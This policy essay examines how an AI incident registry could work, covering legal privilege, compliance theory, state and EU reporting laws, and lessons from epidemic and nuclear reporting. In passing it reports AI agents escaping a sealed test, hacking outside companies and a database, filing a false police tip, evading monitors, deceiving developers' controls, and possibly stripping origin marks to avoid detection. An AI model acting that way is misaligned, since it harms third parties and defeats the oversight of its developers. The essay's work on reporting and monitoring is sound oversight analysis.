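McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This relies on attorney–client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice, and the lawyers' responses, out of discovery. Privilege works less well for routine safety work. After hackers stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank hired investigators through its lawyers, but in 2020 a court ordered it to hand over their report. The court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway, and noted that the bank had given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

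The difficulty is worse for a registry, since a company that shows a privileged document to its competitors normally loses the privilege. Lawyers can therefore help a developer learn from its own incidents, but they may advise it not to tell anyone else. Engineers who receive only the new requirement, without an account of the incident that led to it, may also fail to recognise a similar problem elsewhere.

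A 2005 US law solved this problem for hospitals. They can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and courts and opposing lawyers ordinarily cannot obtain those analyses. Patients' medical records remain available as before. Congress could give the operator of an AI registry similar status, so that developers could file reports without losing the protection.

A limit on evidence is milder because it lets lawyers see a document and only bars them from using it in court for certain purposes. In a suit for damages after an air crash, neither side may use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, although the Board's factual findings are admissible. Federal courts also do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs afterwards. Without that rule, a company might delay a repair for fear of seeming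 to admit fault.

Safe harbours limit penalties rather than the use of evidence. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme within ten days. GovAI recommends trialling similar schemes to encourage AI developers to report early and candidly. A regulator with discretion over its penalties can set one up without new legislation, but it usually cannot stop victims from suing.

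| Tool | What it does | Who can grant it | Main gap for a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney–client privilege | Keeps confidential legal communications secret | Already exists | Lost when a developer shares the document |
| Privilege for safety reports | Keeps the analysis out of discovery and out of court | Legislature | Does not yet exist for AI |
| Limit on evidence | Lets lawyers read a document but restricts its use at trial | Legislature or courts | Plaintiffs and the press may still learn of the incident |
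| Safe harbour | Removes or reduces official penalties | Regulator or legislature | Usually leaves private suits possible |

Of these, a privilege for safety reports would do the most to make reporting less risky for companies, but also the most to keep the people they had harmed from learning what the companies knew.

### What victims need to prove

Suppose a developer discovers in January that its agent sometimes deletes customers' files. It reports the fault to the registry but keeps selling the agent until June. In March a customer loses all its records. If the report is privileged and the developer has written nothing else down, the customer cannot prove that the developer already knew of the danger. The privilege therefore gives the developer less reason to act quickly.

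Legal protection for safety data can depend on why the data was collected. Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a car crash in 1996 at a junction in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already applied for federal money to make the junction safer. Guillen wanted its records of earlier accidents there, but a federal law protected data that local authorities collected when applying for such money. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law and read it narrowly. The county's road department could withhold accident reports that it had gathered for its application, but the sheriff, who had compiled the same reports for police work, could not.

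The decision suggests that a privilege can answer the objection by protecting the analysis a company prepares for the registry while leaving the underlying facts open to courts. In the visa case, the dates, the model, the task, the logs, the original alerts, and what the agent did and how often would remain available. The suspected cause, the estimate of potential harm and the advice to other developers would be confidential. The customer in the invented example could use the January alert to prove what the developer knew, even without seeing the developer's report.

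Facts that are open in principle may still be hard to find. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review would need about 23,500 hours, or nearly twelve years of full-time work. A plaintiff could search the runs with an AI agent, but might miss some of the relevant ones, as Anthropic did. The company's analysis would have identified the few that mattered. A fair privilege should therefore require the developer to give anyone harmed a plain statement of the facts and point them to the relevant logs. It should also apply only if the developer has told the victims about the incident, since they may not have noticed it.

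Legislators could deal with late repair by making protection conditional. The Department of Justice has long spared the first cartel member to confess from prosecution, but since 2022 it has done so only if the company reports promptly after discovering the offence and tries to repair the harm. A safe harbour for AI incidents could similarly require a report within days and end if the developer left a known fault unrepaired. The deadline should run from discovery, so that a company that finds an old incident still has a reason to report it. Developers might then look less hard for incidents, so the protection would also have to depend on adequate monitoring.

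An American privilege would not bind courts elsewhere. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software, including AI systems, counts as a product. A person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. European judges can protect trade secrets, but a German court might still order a developer that sells in Europe to disclose a report that is privileged in California.

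## Compliance without a treaty

Developers who founded a registry without a treaty might be no worse off than states, because a treaty gives governments few means of enforcement. Keohane described regimes as decentralised institutions, whose rules may authorise a penalty but leave individual members to impose it. Developers can at least sue one another for breach of contract.

The trade regime shows how weak such penalties can be. Under the GATT, members could let an injured country withdraw trade concessions from the one that had broken the rules. By the time *After Hegemony* was published in 1984, they had done this once, in 1952, when they allowed the Netherlands to restrict imports of American flour because the United States was restricting dairy imports. The Dutch did not enforce the restriction, and the Americans did not change their policy. The World Trade Organization, which succeeded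 the GATT in 1995, authorises retaliation more readily, but the injured country still has to carry it out.

States keep most of their agreements. Keohane wanted to explain why they do so even against what he called their myopic self-interest, the choice that looks best when a government considers one issue in isolation. He argued that members put up with rules they dislike partly because a regime is hard to replace. He also pointed to retaliation, precedent, reputation and the links between issues.

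Some of this compliance is only formal. In the 1970s the United States often persuaded exporting countries to limit their own sales "voluntarily", which had much the same effect as an import quota without openly breaking the GATT's rules. Members of a registry could similarly comply in form only by recording a control incident as a software fault or a badly configured test.

### Retaliation, precedent and reputation

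Retaliation is unreliable because it burdens the country that retaliates. If a violation does a little harm to many countries, each would rather leave the response to another. Withholding an incident report creates the same problem, since every other member loses one lesson and none has much reason to start a dispute.

A government may also obey a rule because breaking it would encourage others to break it. Keohane thought this a weak motive, because the offender keeps the whole benefit and bears only part of the harm. Suppose a developer in a six-member registry gains 4 units by withholding a report, and its bad example does 6 units of harm, split equally among the members. The developer bears 1 unit of that harm, so its net gain is 3 units.

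Reputation works better because only the offender suffers the loss. Governments choose partners partly by their past conduct, so a government that breaks its word will find it harder to make agreements later. Keohane compared this with societies that have no central authority, where people watch for signs of bad character to predict what someone will do next.

In a footnote, however, he adds, citing the legal scholar Philip Heymann, that concern for reputation makes an actor obey rules only if its conduct is not secret and others can still retaliate effectively. This condition is a serious problem for a registry, where the most likely violation is failing to report an incident.

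| Reason to comply | If members know of a withheld report | If the incident stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | They may expel the offender or stop sharing with it | They do not know that anyone has broken the rules |
| Precedent | Others may start to withhold reports | There is no example to follow |
| Reputation | The offender loses trust | The offender keeps its good name |
| Linked issues | The offender may lose other agreements | Its other dealings continue |

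States have hidden violations too. From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, Soviet whalers killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere but reported fewer than 3,000 to the International Whaling Commission. Soviet scientists revealed the real figures in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and so had no reputation to protect.

Two AI incidents in 2026 became embarrassing mainly because of how the public or the victim heard about them. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach a month after discovering it, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should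 have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

A company that expects an incident to become public anyway has good reason to report it early. But the public record omits incidents that companies successfully kept secret, so it probably makes reputation look more effective than it is.

### When one broken promise affects other dealings

In Keohane's example, a government under pressure from its nut and bolt makers might want to restrict imports, but it hesitates because other countries could respond by closing their markets to its semiconductors. Governments belong to many regimes at once, so breaking a rule in one can harm their interests in another. This makes cooperation possible on issues where it would fail if each were handled separately.

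Linking the registry to members' other dealings would work like a bond in the reporting game, because a member caught withholding a report would lose more. If reporting lowers a developer's payoff by 8 units and an offender would also lose other dealings worth 24, detecting one withheld report in four is enough to deter withholding. Without the link, detection had to be certain. But if withheld reports are never detected, the expected loss is zero however much the developer has at stake.

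Developers have many dealings with each other that they could link to incident reporting. Google and Amazon, for example, sell computing power to Anthropic, their competitor. But rivals that jointly threatened to cut off a company's computing power for failing to file a report would risk an antitrust suit for organising a boycott. Governments can trade concessions in one field for compliance in another much more freely than companies can.

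A government can also make such threats against companies. Emil Michael, the US defence official designing the federal reporting process, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers if AI companies do not cooperate, according to The Information (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Losing foreign customers could hurt a large developer far more than expulsion from a registry. The proposed MONITOR Act would create an even stronger link by requiring federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) count it among three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

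Threats of this size can backfire if officials apply them to the incident itself rather than to its concealment. A developer that might lose an export licence because its agent broke into a database has more reason to hide the break-in. The threat encourages reporting only if the developer risks more by concealing an incident than by admitting it.

### Whether a good record proves anything

Political scientists disagree about what widespread compliance shows. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate terms they can accept, and following an existing rule saves them from reconsidering every decision. When they fail to comply, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change domestic policy. On this view, punishment is mostly irrelevant, and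 a regime should clarify its rules, help struggling members, and ask those that fall short to explain themselves.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply readily because most treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow agreements need hardly any enforcement, but states are more tempted to cheat on deeper ones, which therefore need larger penalties.

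The reporting game supports their reasoning, since developers need far less threat of detection to report an incident when reporting puts little burden on them. A registry could therefore achieve perfect compliance by requiring reports only of trivial incidents, so nobody could tell from its compliance record alone whether it was working.

Both accounts fit parts of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's managers did not grasp the significance of the early signs that staff saw in May, which is a failure of capacity of the kind the Chayeses described. A fine would not have helped them understand those signs, but better escalation rules and advice from other developers might have. Google's two months of silence about Gemini could have had a similar explanation, but it could also have been a choice, in which case advice would have done little.

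The dispute also affects how to judge existing schemes. The Frontier Model Forum's published terms do not oblige members to report their own agents' failures. The White House accord is voluntary and, as Stan notes, sets no deadline for the outside auditors to finish their work. Companies could honour both arrangements without telling competitors about any control incident. A duty to report such incidents to competitors would be much deeper by Downs and colleagues' measure.

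For a new registry, the Chayeses' approach is probably the better place to start, because members will make many honest mistakes while definitions are unsettled. The operator could respond to a late report with questions and help. The registry would still need penalties for a member that knew the rule, understood the incident and did not report it.

### Contracts, insurers and employees

Members could sign a contract that sets a payment for each report they withhold. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate, but not if its purpose is to punish. The loss from missing a report's lessons is hard to calculate. More usefully, the contract could give the registry's operator a right to inspect logs. A court could order a company to honor that right, whereas states sometimes grant one another inspection rights by treaty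 but seldom face a court with power over them if they turn inspectors away.

States can also expel a member from a regime, but they can rarely do so when the regime needs every major power. A registry with six members has the same difficulty with its leading developer. Expulsion would also put the public at risk, because the expelled company would stop receiving warnings while it continued to run agents. The registry's operator could reduce this risk by cutting off detailed reports but still sending urgent alerts.

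Insurers can penalize a developer for hiding an incident, even long afterwards. A developer that applies for liability cover may have to answer questions about past incidents. If it lies about something important and later makes a claim, the insurer can often cancel the policy or refuse to pay, so the insurer has a financial reason to search old records. Insurers have long put pressure on nuclear operators in comparable ways. However, the largest AI companies, which have the most to report, may be rich enough to do without insurance.

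Employees can directly undermine a developer's secrecy by reporting what they know. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell them each month what the company has done about their concerns.

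Suppose each employee who knows of a hidden incident has a 3% chance of speaking out. If five people know, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or about 14%. If 30 know, it is about 60%. If a member loses 4 units by reporting, detecting one withheld report in six (about 17%) is enough to deter concealment, so 30 people would be enough and five would fall just short. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but colleagues may all trust the same manager or fear the same lawyer. A company could also lower its risk of exposure by telling as few people as possible, in which case the engineers who most need to learn from the incident might never hear of it.

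The California protection covers fewer disclosures than a registry would need. An employee who disclosed the visa applications would have trouble showing a catastrophic risk. Registry members could fill this gap by promising not to punish staff who report any control incident to the operator.

### What the law requires developers to report

The clearest advantage of a developer registry over an international regime is that a government can use statutes to impose a duty on companies that never agreed to it. The main laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties than in the harm they cover.

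| Scheme | Who must report | What | To whom | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
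| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
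| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As under the Act | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | None of its own; the Act still applies |
| US federal process | All AI companies, according to the White House | Incidents involving their models | Federal officials, through a system still in design | Immediately | None specified |

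Article 55 legally requires developers to report without undue delay, but the EU's deadlines in days come from the code, which developers sign voluntarily. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

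The American fines are small for such companies. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay at most $1 million, or 0.002% of its revenue, for one violation in California, whereas an EU fine could reach $1.5 billion. A California developer below the $500 million threshold must also report, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information about 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The count includes any country with such arrangements, whether or not developers use them.

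### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in harm;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
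- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California officials understandably concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell short of the reporting threshold. The agents did not steal OpenAI's weights or cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI arguably lost control of them, but they injured nobody.

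The deception category is the only one that does not require actual harm, so it comes closest to covering a near miss. But an agent can escape a sealed environment without deceiving its developer. Even if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company, it could have argued that a test of hacking skill was bound to bring out such behaviour, and the state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. New York's shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference.

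*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while letting government check their claims. A threshold based mainly on injury is awkward for a law meant to produce evidence, because officials receive their most detailed evidence after someone has been hurt. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a summary of possible dangers is a poor substitute for an account of something that went wrong.

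European law is more open to interpretation. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside this definition. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

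The breach happened during testing, which adds to the doubt. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it covers testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended the test to be sealed, but its agents escaped into the real world. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such models at all.

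The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews' reporting, says the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. A regulator can therefore get information about an incident even when it is unclear whether the developer had to report it.

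But it has to know that the incident happened. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, and that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

### Reports that stop with the authorities

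A developer can satisfy all these laws without telling its competitors anything. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but outsiders cannot demand them under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, containing only anonymised and combined information. Because there are so few developers and the threshold is so high, the first summaries may contain almost nothing.

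This confidentiality is reasonable because the reports may describe trade secrets or unrepaired weaknesses. But a developer whose agents are about to fail in the same way needs the lesson within days, so a yearly total won't help it. The authorities could send other developers a short warning as soon as they had removed the sensitive details. This would not conflict with the purpose of these laws.

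### The federal process

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, declared in October 2026 that AI companies must disclose incidents and remedy the harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

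The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Michael's system is to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so a company that ignored the system would apparently break no reporting statute, though it might lose the administration's goodwill.

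Hoefer explains that the task force is concerned with a wider range of incidents than the voluntary October guidance from NIST and its partners. But *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) points out that the guidance is aimed at training and evaluation, especially of unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 came from this kind of work, which the state laws cover only when the harm is severe.

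Accounts of the task force's November meeting differ. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by a software vendor, reports that officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that disclose critical incidents. If the second account is right, the government moved within a month from threatening companies that stayed silent to offering something like a safe harbour. The two policies can work together if the government protects companies that report and threatens only those that don't.

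### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

GovAI wants much broader legal duties, while the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report. GovAI's seven recommendations from September 2026 are mostly compatible with this warning.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it could change | Fit with the Forum's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Make near-miss reporting mandatory | Authorities would hear of failures before anyone is hurt | Conflicts: the Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses |
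| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Would reach the kind of work behind most of the 2026 incidents | Compatible, if the definitions are precise |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Less reliance on the developer's own account | Compatible, but makes reporting more burdensome |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Victims could find out whose agent had attacked them | Compatible |
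| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could check a report later | Compatible |
| Pilot safe harbours | Candour would carry a smaller penalty | Supports it |
| Require repairs, check them and ensure that lessons spread | Other developers would learn from a report | Compatible, if sharing creates no extra penalty |

Attribution deserves more attention than it usually gets because it addresses the problem in Keohane's footnote. Hugging Face detected an intruder but did not at first know which model was responsible. If agents carried a reliable mark of their origin, a victim could name the developer, and the developer could no longer rely on silence to hide its role. An agent trying to avoid detection might remove the mark, so the mark would need to be hard to tamper with.

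The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about reporting near misses. The Forum argues that overly broad definitions would bury important reports under unimportant ones. The first pass of Anthropic's search of its transcripts flagged 9.2 million of them, which shows how easily this could happen. But the Forum's members would be subject to the new duties, so they also have an interest in keeping them narrow. GovAI's case is stronger for serious near misses, such as an agent that gained control of an outside system but did no damage. A law could require prompt reports of those and leave the rest to the registry.

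Legislators can meet most of the Forum's concern by requiring developers to report an incident, such as a break-in, whether or not they tell their competitors. Joining the registry then creates no new obligation. However, a registry report still shows that the company knew about the incident on a certain date, which helps a regulator prove that a deadline has passed. The law could treat the registry report as meeting the deadline if the developer agreed to let the operator forward a basic notice.

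The Forum also cautions against deadlines that assume the developer has already found the root cause, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports. The EU code largely avoids this problem by requiring first, intermediate and final reports in sequence. A registry could use the same sequence. Engineers could then write one account for both the regulator and other developers, and add the technical details only to the developers' version.

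### Can one registry both teach and police?

Ronald Mitchell's *Sources of Transparency* (1998) distinguishes two purposes for which a regime collects information. A compliance-oriented information system shows whether particular members have kept their commitments, so it must identify them. An effectiveness-oriented system shows whether the members together are solving the problem. Anonymous reports or totals are often enough for this, and they give members less reason to lie.

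A registry that uses the same reports for both teaching and policing will probably teach badly. Suppose the operator passes every report to a regulator, and the risk of punishment raises a developer's loss from reporting from 4 units to 8. In the reporting game, detection would then have to increase sixfold just to make developers as willing to report as they were before.

Mitchell also distinguishes between members' reports about themselves, reports by others, and direct measurement of the problem. During the Cold War, satellites let each superpower count some of the other's missiles without relying on the other's reports. Developers cannot observe each other's tests this way, but victims, employees and outside evaluators can report what they see. The registry's operator could measure the problem directly by running the same test on every member's models. If fewer agents each year went looking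 for a real website when a practice page failed, that would be evidence of progress that did not depend on members reporting their own incidents.

The registry could then enforce only two duties, looking for incidents and reporting them. Members would disclose how many runs they had searched, how long they kept logs and how quickly they reported incidents, and would not be punished for the incidents themselves. An auditor could check these answers by reading a random sample of runs. If a member had hidden a failure that occurred in 20 separate runs, a 5% sample would have a 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, chance of including at least one of them. A failure confined to one run would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample. To reach the one-in-six rate for such failures, the auditor would have to read about 17% of all runs, or some 24,000 of the 141,006 in Anthropic's July review.

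At ten minutes each, that is 4,000 hours of work. An AI reviewer would be faster, but it might miss the same incidents that the monitors missed. When the auditor found a hidden incident, it could tell the members that the company had broken its promise and give the technical facts to the operator for teaching. The company would still have to give regulators any reports the law required, despite the registry's confidentiality.

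## How registries among states and among firms have performed

Governments have warned one another about epidemics and reactor faults for decades, and companies in several dangerous industries have set up their own reporting systems. Their record is the best available evidence of how much registries achieve. In each case it matters who reports to whom, what protects the reporter, what happens to a member that fails to report, and what results anyone has measured.

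### More reports or more incidents

The number of reports can rise while a technology becomes safer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, distinguish three influences on the count: how much people use a technology, how often it fails per unit of use, and how likely somebody is to notice and report a failure. In symbols, the expected number of reports is

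*R* = *E* · *f* · *p*

where *E* is the amount of use, *f* is the failure rate and *p* is the share of failures that reach the registry.

Suppose developers carry out 100,000 test runs in a year, one run in 10,000 leads to an incident, and they report half of the incidents. The registry receives five reports. The next year they carry out 300,000 runs, one in 20,000 leads to an incident, and they report 80% of the incidents. There are now 15 incidents and 12 reports. Reports have more than doubled although each run is half as risky, and a registry operator that saw only the reports might conclude that the agents were getting worse.

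Self-driving cars are a rare case in AI where analysts can calculate a collision rate, because companies testing them in California must report their collisions and the state records the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage, had only 75 incidents involving such cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average delay of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues compared the two records and concluded that statistical models could not measure risk from press reports without expert help. For frontier developers, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of test runs, which few of them publish.

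### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that could threaten health across borders, as WHO explains. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and another 24 to notify WHO if it may be an international emergency. It also has 24 hours to answer when WHO asks about a rumour.

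Countries have often suffered for reporting disease outbreaks. By a common estimate, Peru lost about $770 million in exports and tourism after it reported cholera in 1991. When China concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic in 2003, WHO had little authority to act on anything but governments' own reports. The revised regulations, in force since 2007, let WHO use unofficial sources such as journalists and doctors, ask the government to verify their reports, and inform other countries if the government will not cooperate. WHO learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a city website on 31 December 2019. It asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January, later than the regulations allow.

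WHO's power to publish changes a government's calculation. Suppose a country would lose *c* in trade and travel if the world learned of an outbreak, and a further *k* in trust if the world learned that it had hidden the outbreak. A country that reports loses *c*. If it stays silent, the news gets out anyway with probability *q*, so its expected loss is *q*(*c* + *k*). It does at least as well by reporting if

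*k* ≥ *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If *c* is 10 and the chance of exposure is 50%, the loss of trust would have to be at least 10. If the chance is 80%, 2.5 is enough. Ge (2022) found a change of this kind after the reform, with governments that might previously have been reluctant to disclose outbreaks now doing so more often. WHO cannot fine anybody, so this is good evidence for Keohane's view that an organisation can be useful mainly through information. The operator of an AI registry would have a similar power if it could hear from victims and warn members before the developer responsible had confirmed anything.

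Compliance with the deadlines is still uneven. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that WHO assessed 472 events in 2025 and substantiated 396. WHO sent governments 255 requests for verification and received 61% of the answers within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan, who writes for the campaign group Third World Network, complains that WHO did not say what happened to the other hundred or so requests. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) acknowledged delays in notification and verification during 2023.

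These two annual accounts also show that a count alone reveals little. WHO posted updates on its secure website for governments about 47 country-specific events in 2023 and 88 new or continuing events in 2025. The number may be higher because there were more outbreaks, because governments became more open, or because WHO counted differently.

### When other members punish the reporter

Governments are in theory better placed than companies to protect a member that reports, because the countries that might close their borders belong to the same regime. The International Health Regulations let countries go beyond WHO's advice only if they can justify it on public health grounds, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog explains. But during the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, close to a quarter of countries imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's recommendations.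 Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that declaring an international emergency can provoke such barriers when the declaration doesn't raise the penalty for breaking the rules.

Uganda had this experience in 2026. On 15 May it confirmed a case of Ebola in a man who had arrived from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO advised all countries against restricting travel and trade, but the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates barred travellers from Uganda (The Standard's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions*). In June, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the restrictions unnecessary because Uganda was reporting transparently (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026)). In late July, when Uganda had gone three weeks without a new case, the African Union's health agency was still asking the United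 States to lift its restrictions (allAfrica's *Africa CDC Urges U.S. to Lift Uganda Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026)).

Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 cases and two deaths. In October, Uganda itself barred people who had been in Congo from travelling through the country, after two such travellers tested positive on arrival in Kenya and Nigeria (Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026)). The government had some reason for this, but its decision shows that frightened members find it hard to keep a promise of restraint. Competing developers, who cannot promise anything on behalf of their customers, may therefore be less disadvantaged than they seem.

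Fear of trade and travel barriers also affects when governments report outbreaks. *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop's study of outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that governments' unwillingness to report causes delays, although policy has focused on improving their ability to detect disease.

Both problems can occur in the same system, but poor detection seems to have mattered more in Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, WHO heard of an unexplained illness on 5 May, and a laboratory confirmed Ebola on 15 May. WHO (2026) calls this a four-week gap in detection, although its dates make it about three. The true gap was probably longer, since Think Global Health (2026) notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the first infection at around 1 April, and that the Red Cross thought three of its workers had caught the disease in late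 March.

The most widely available tests in Congo did not reliably detect the Bundibugyo species of the virus, and the first 20 samples came back negative. Samples then had to travel to the capital from a province at war. When the outbreak was confirmed, there were already 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as when the West African epidemic became public in 2014. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The late start surely made the epidemic harder to contain, but so did fighting in the region, and nobody can say how many cases a faster report would have prevented.

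A requirement to notify within 24 hours could not shorten the weeks in which doctors did not know what they were seeing. AI developers also have difficulty recognizing incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, and the monitors it tried on old incidents missed one of the break-ins.

### Nuclear faults reported between governments

Governments also exchange reports about nuclear power plants through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency began in the early 1980s and now runs with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). More than 30 countries take part, including nearly all those with nuclear power. A plant reports a fault to its national regulator, and a national coordinator, usually at the regulator, decides whether the lesson is worth sending abroad.

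The system protects reporters mainly by limiting who can read the reports. Regulators, plant operators and their technical advisers can see them, while the public gets only periodic summaries. A country that sends no reports faces no penalty. In recent years members have sent roughly 80 to 100 reports annually, or about one for every five reactors in the world. A low number could result from safe plants, strict selection by the coordinators or a lack of interest, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

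An incident in one country sometimes leads to safety changes in others. In 1992 a valve opened at the Barsebäck nuclear plant in Sweden, and the steam blew insulation off nearby pipes. The debris clogged filters in the emergency cooling system much faster than engineers had thought possible. The Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together to study the problem, and plants in several countries enlarged or replaced their filters. But regulators also learn from each other through visits, conferences and manufacturers, so one cannot credit the reporting system alone. There is no reliable estimate of how many accidents it has prevented.

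The worst failure of openness was by the Soviet government, which thought it could keep reactor accidents secret. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown that revealed dangerous weaknesses in its design. The Soviet authorities told neither other countries nor most of the operators who ran similar reactors. When one of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the government said nothing until after workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden had set off radiation alarms two days later. People in Sweden could detect the fallout but could not have detected the 1975 fault, and most control incidents are like that fault because they leave nothing for outsiders to measure.

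### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

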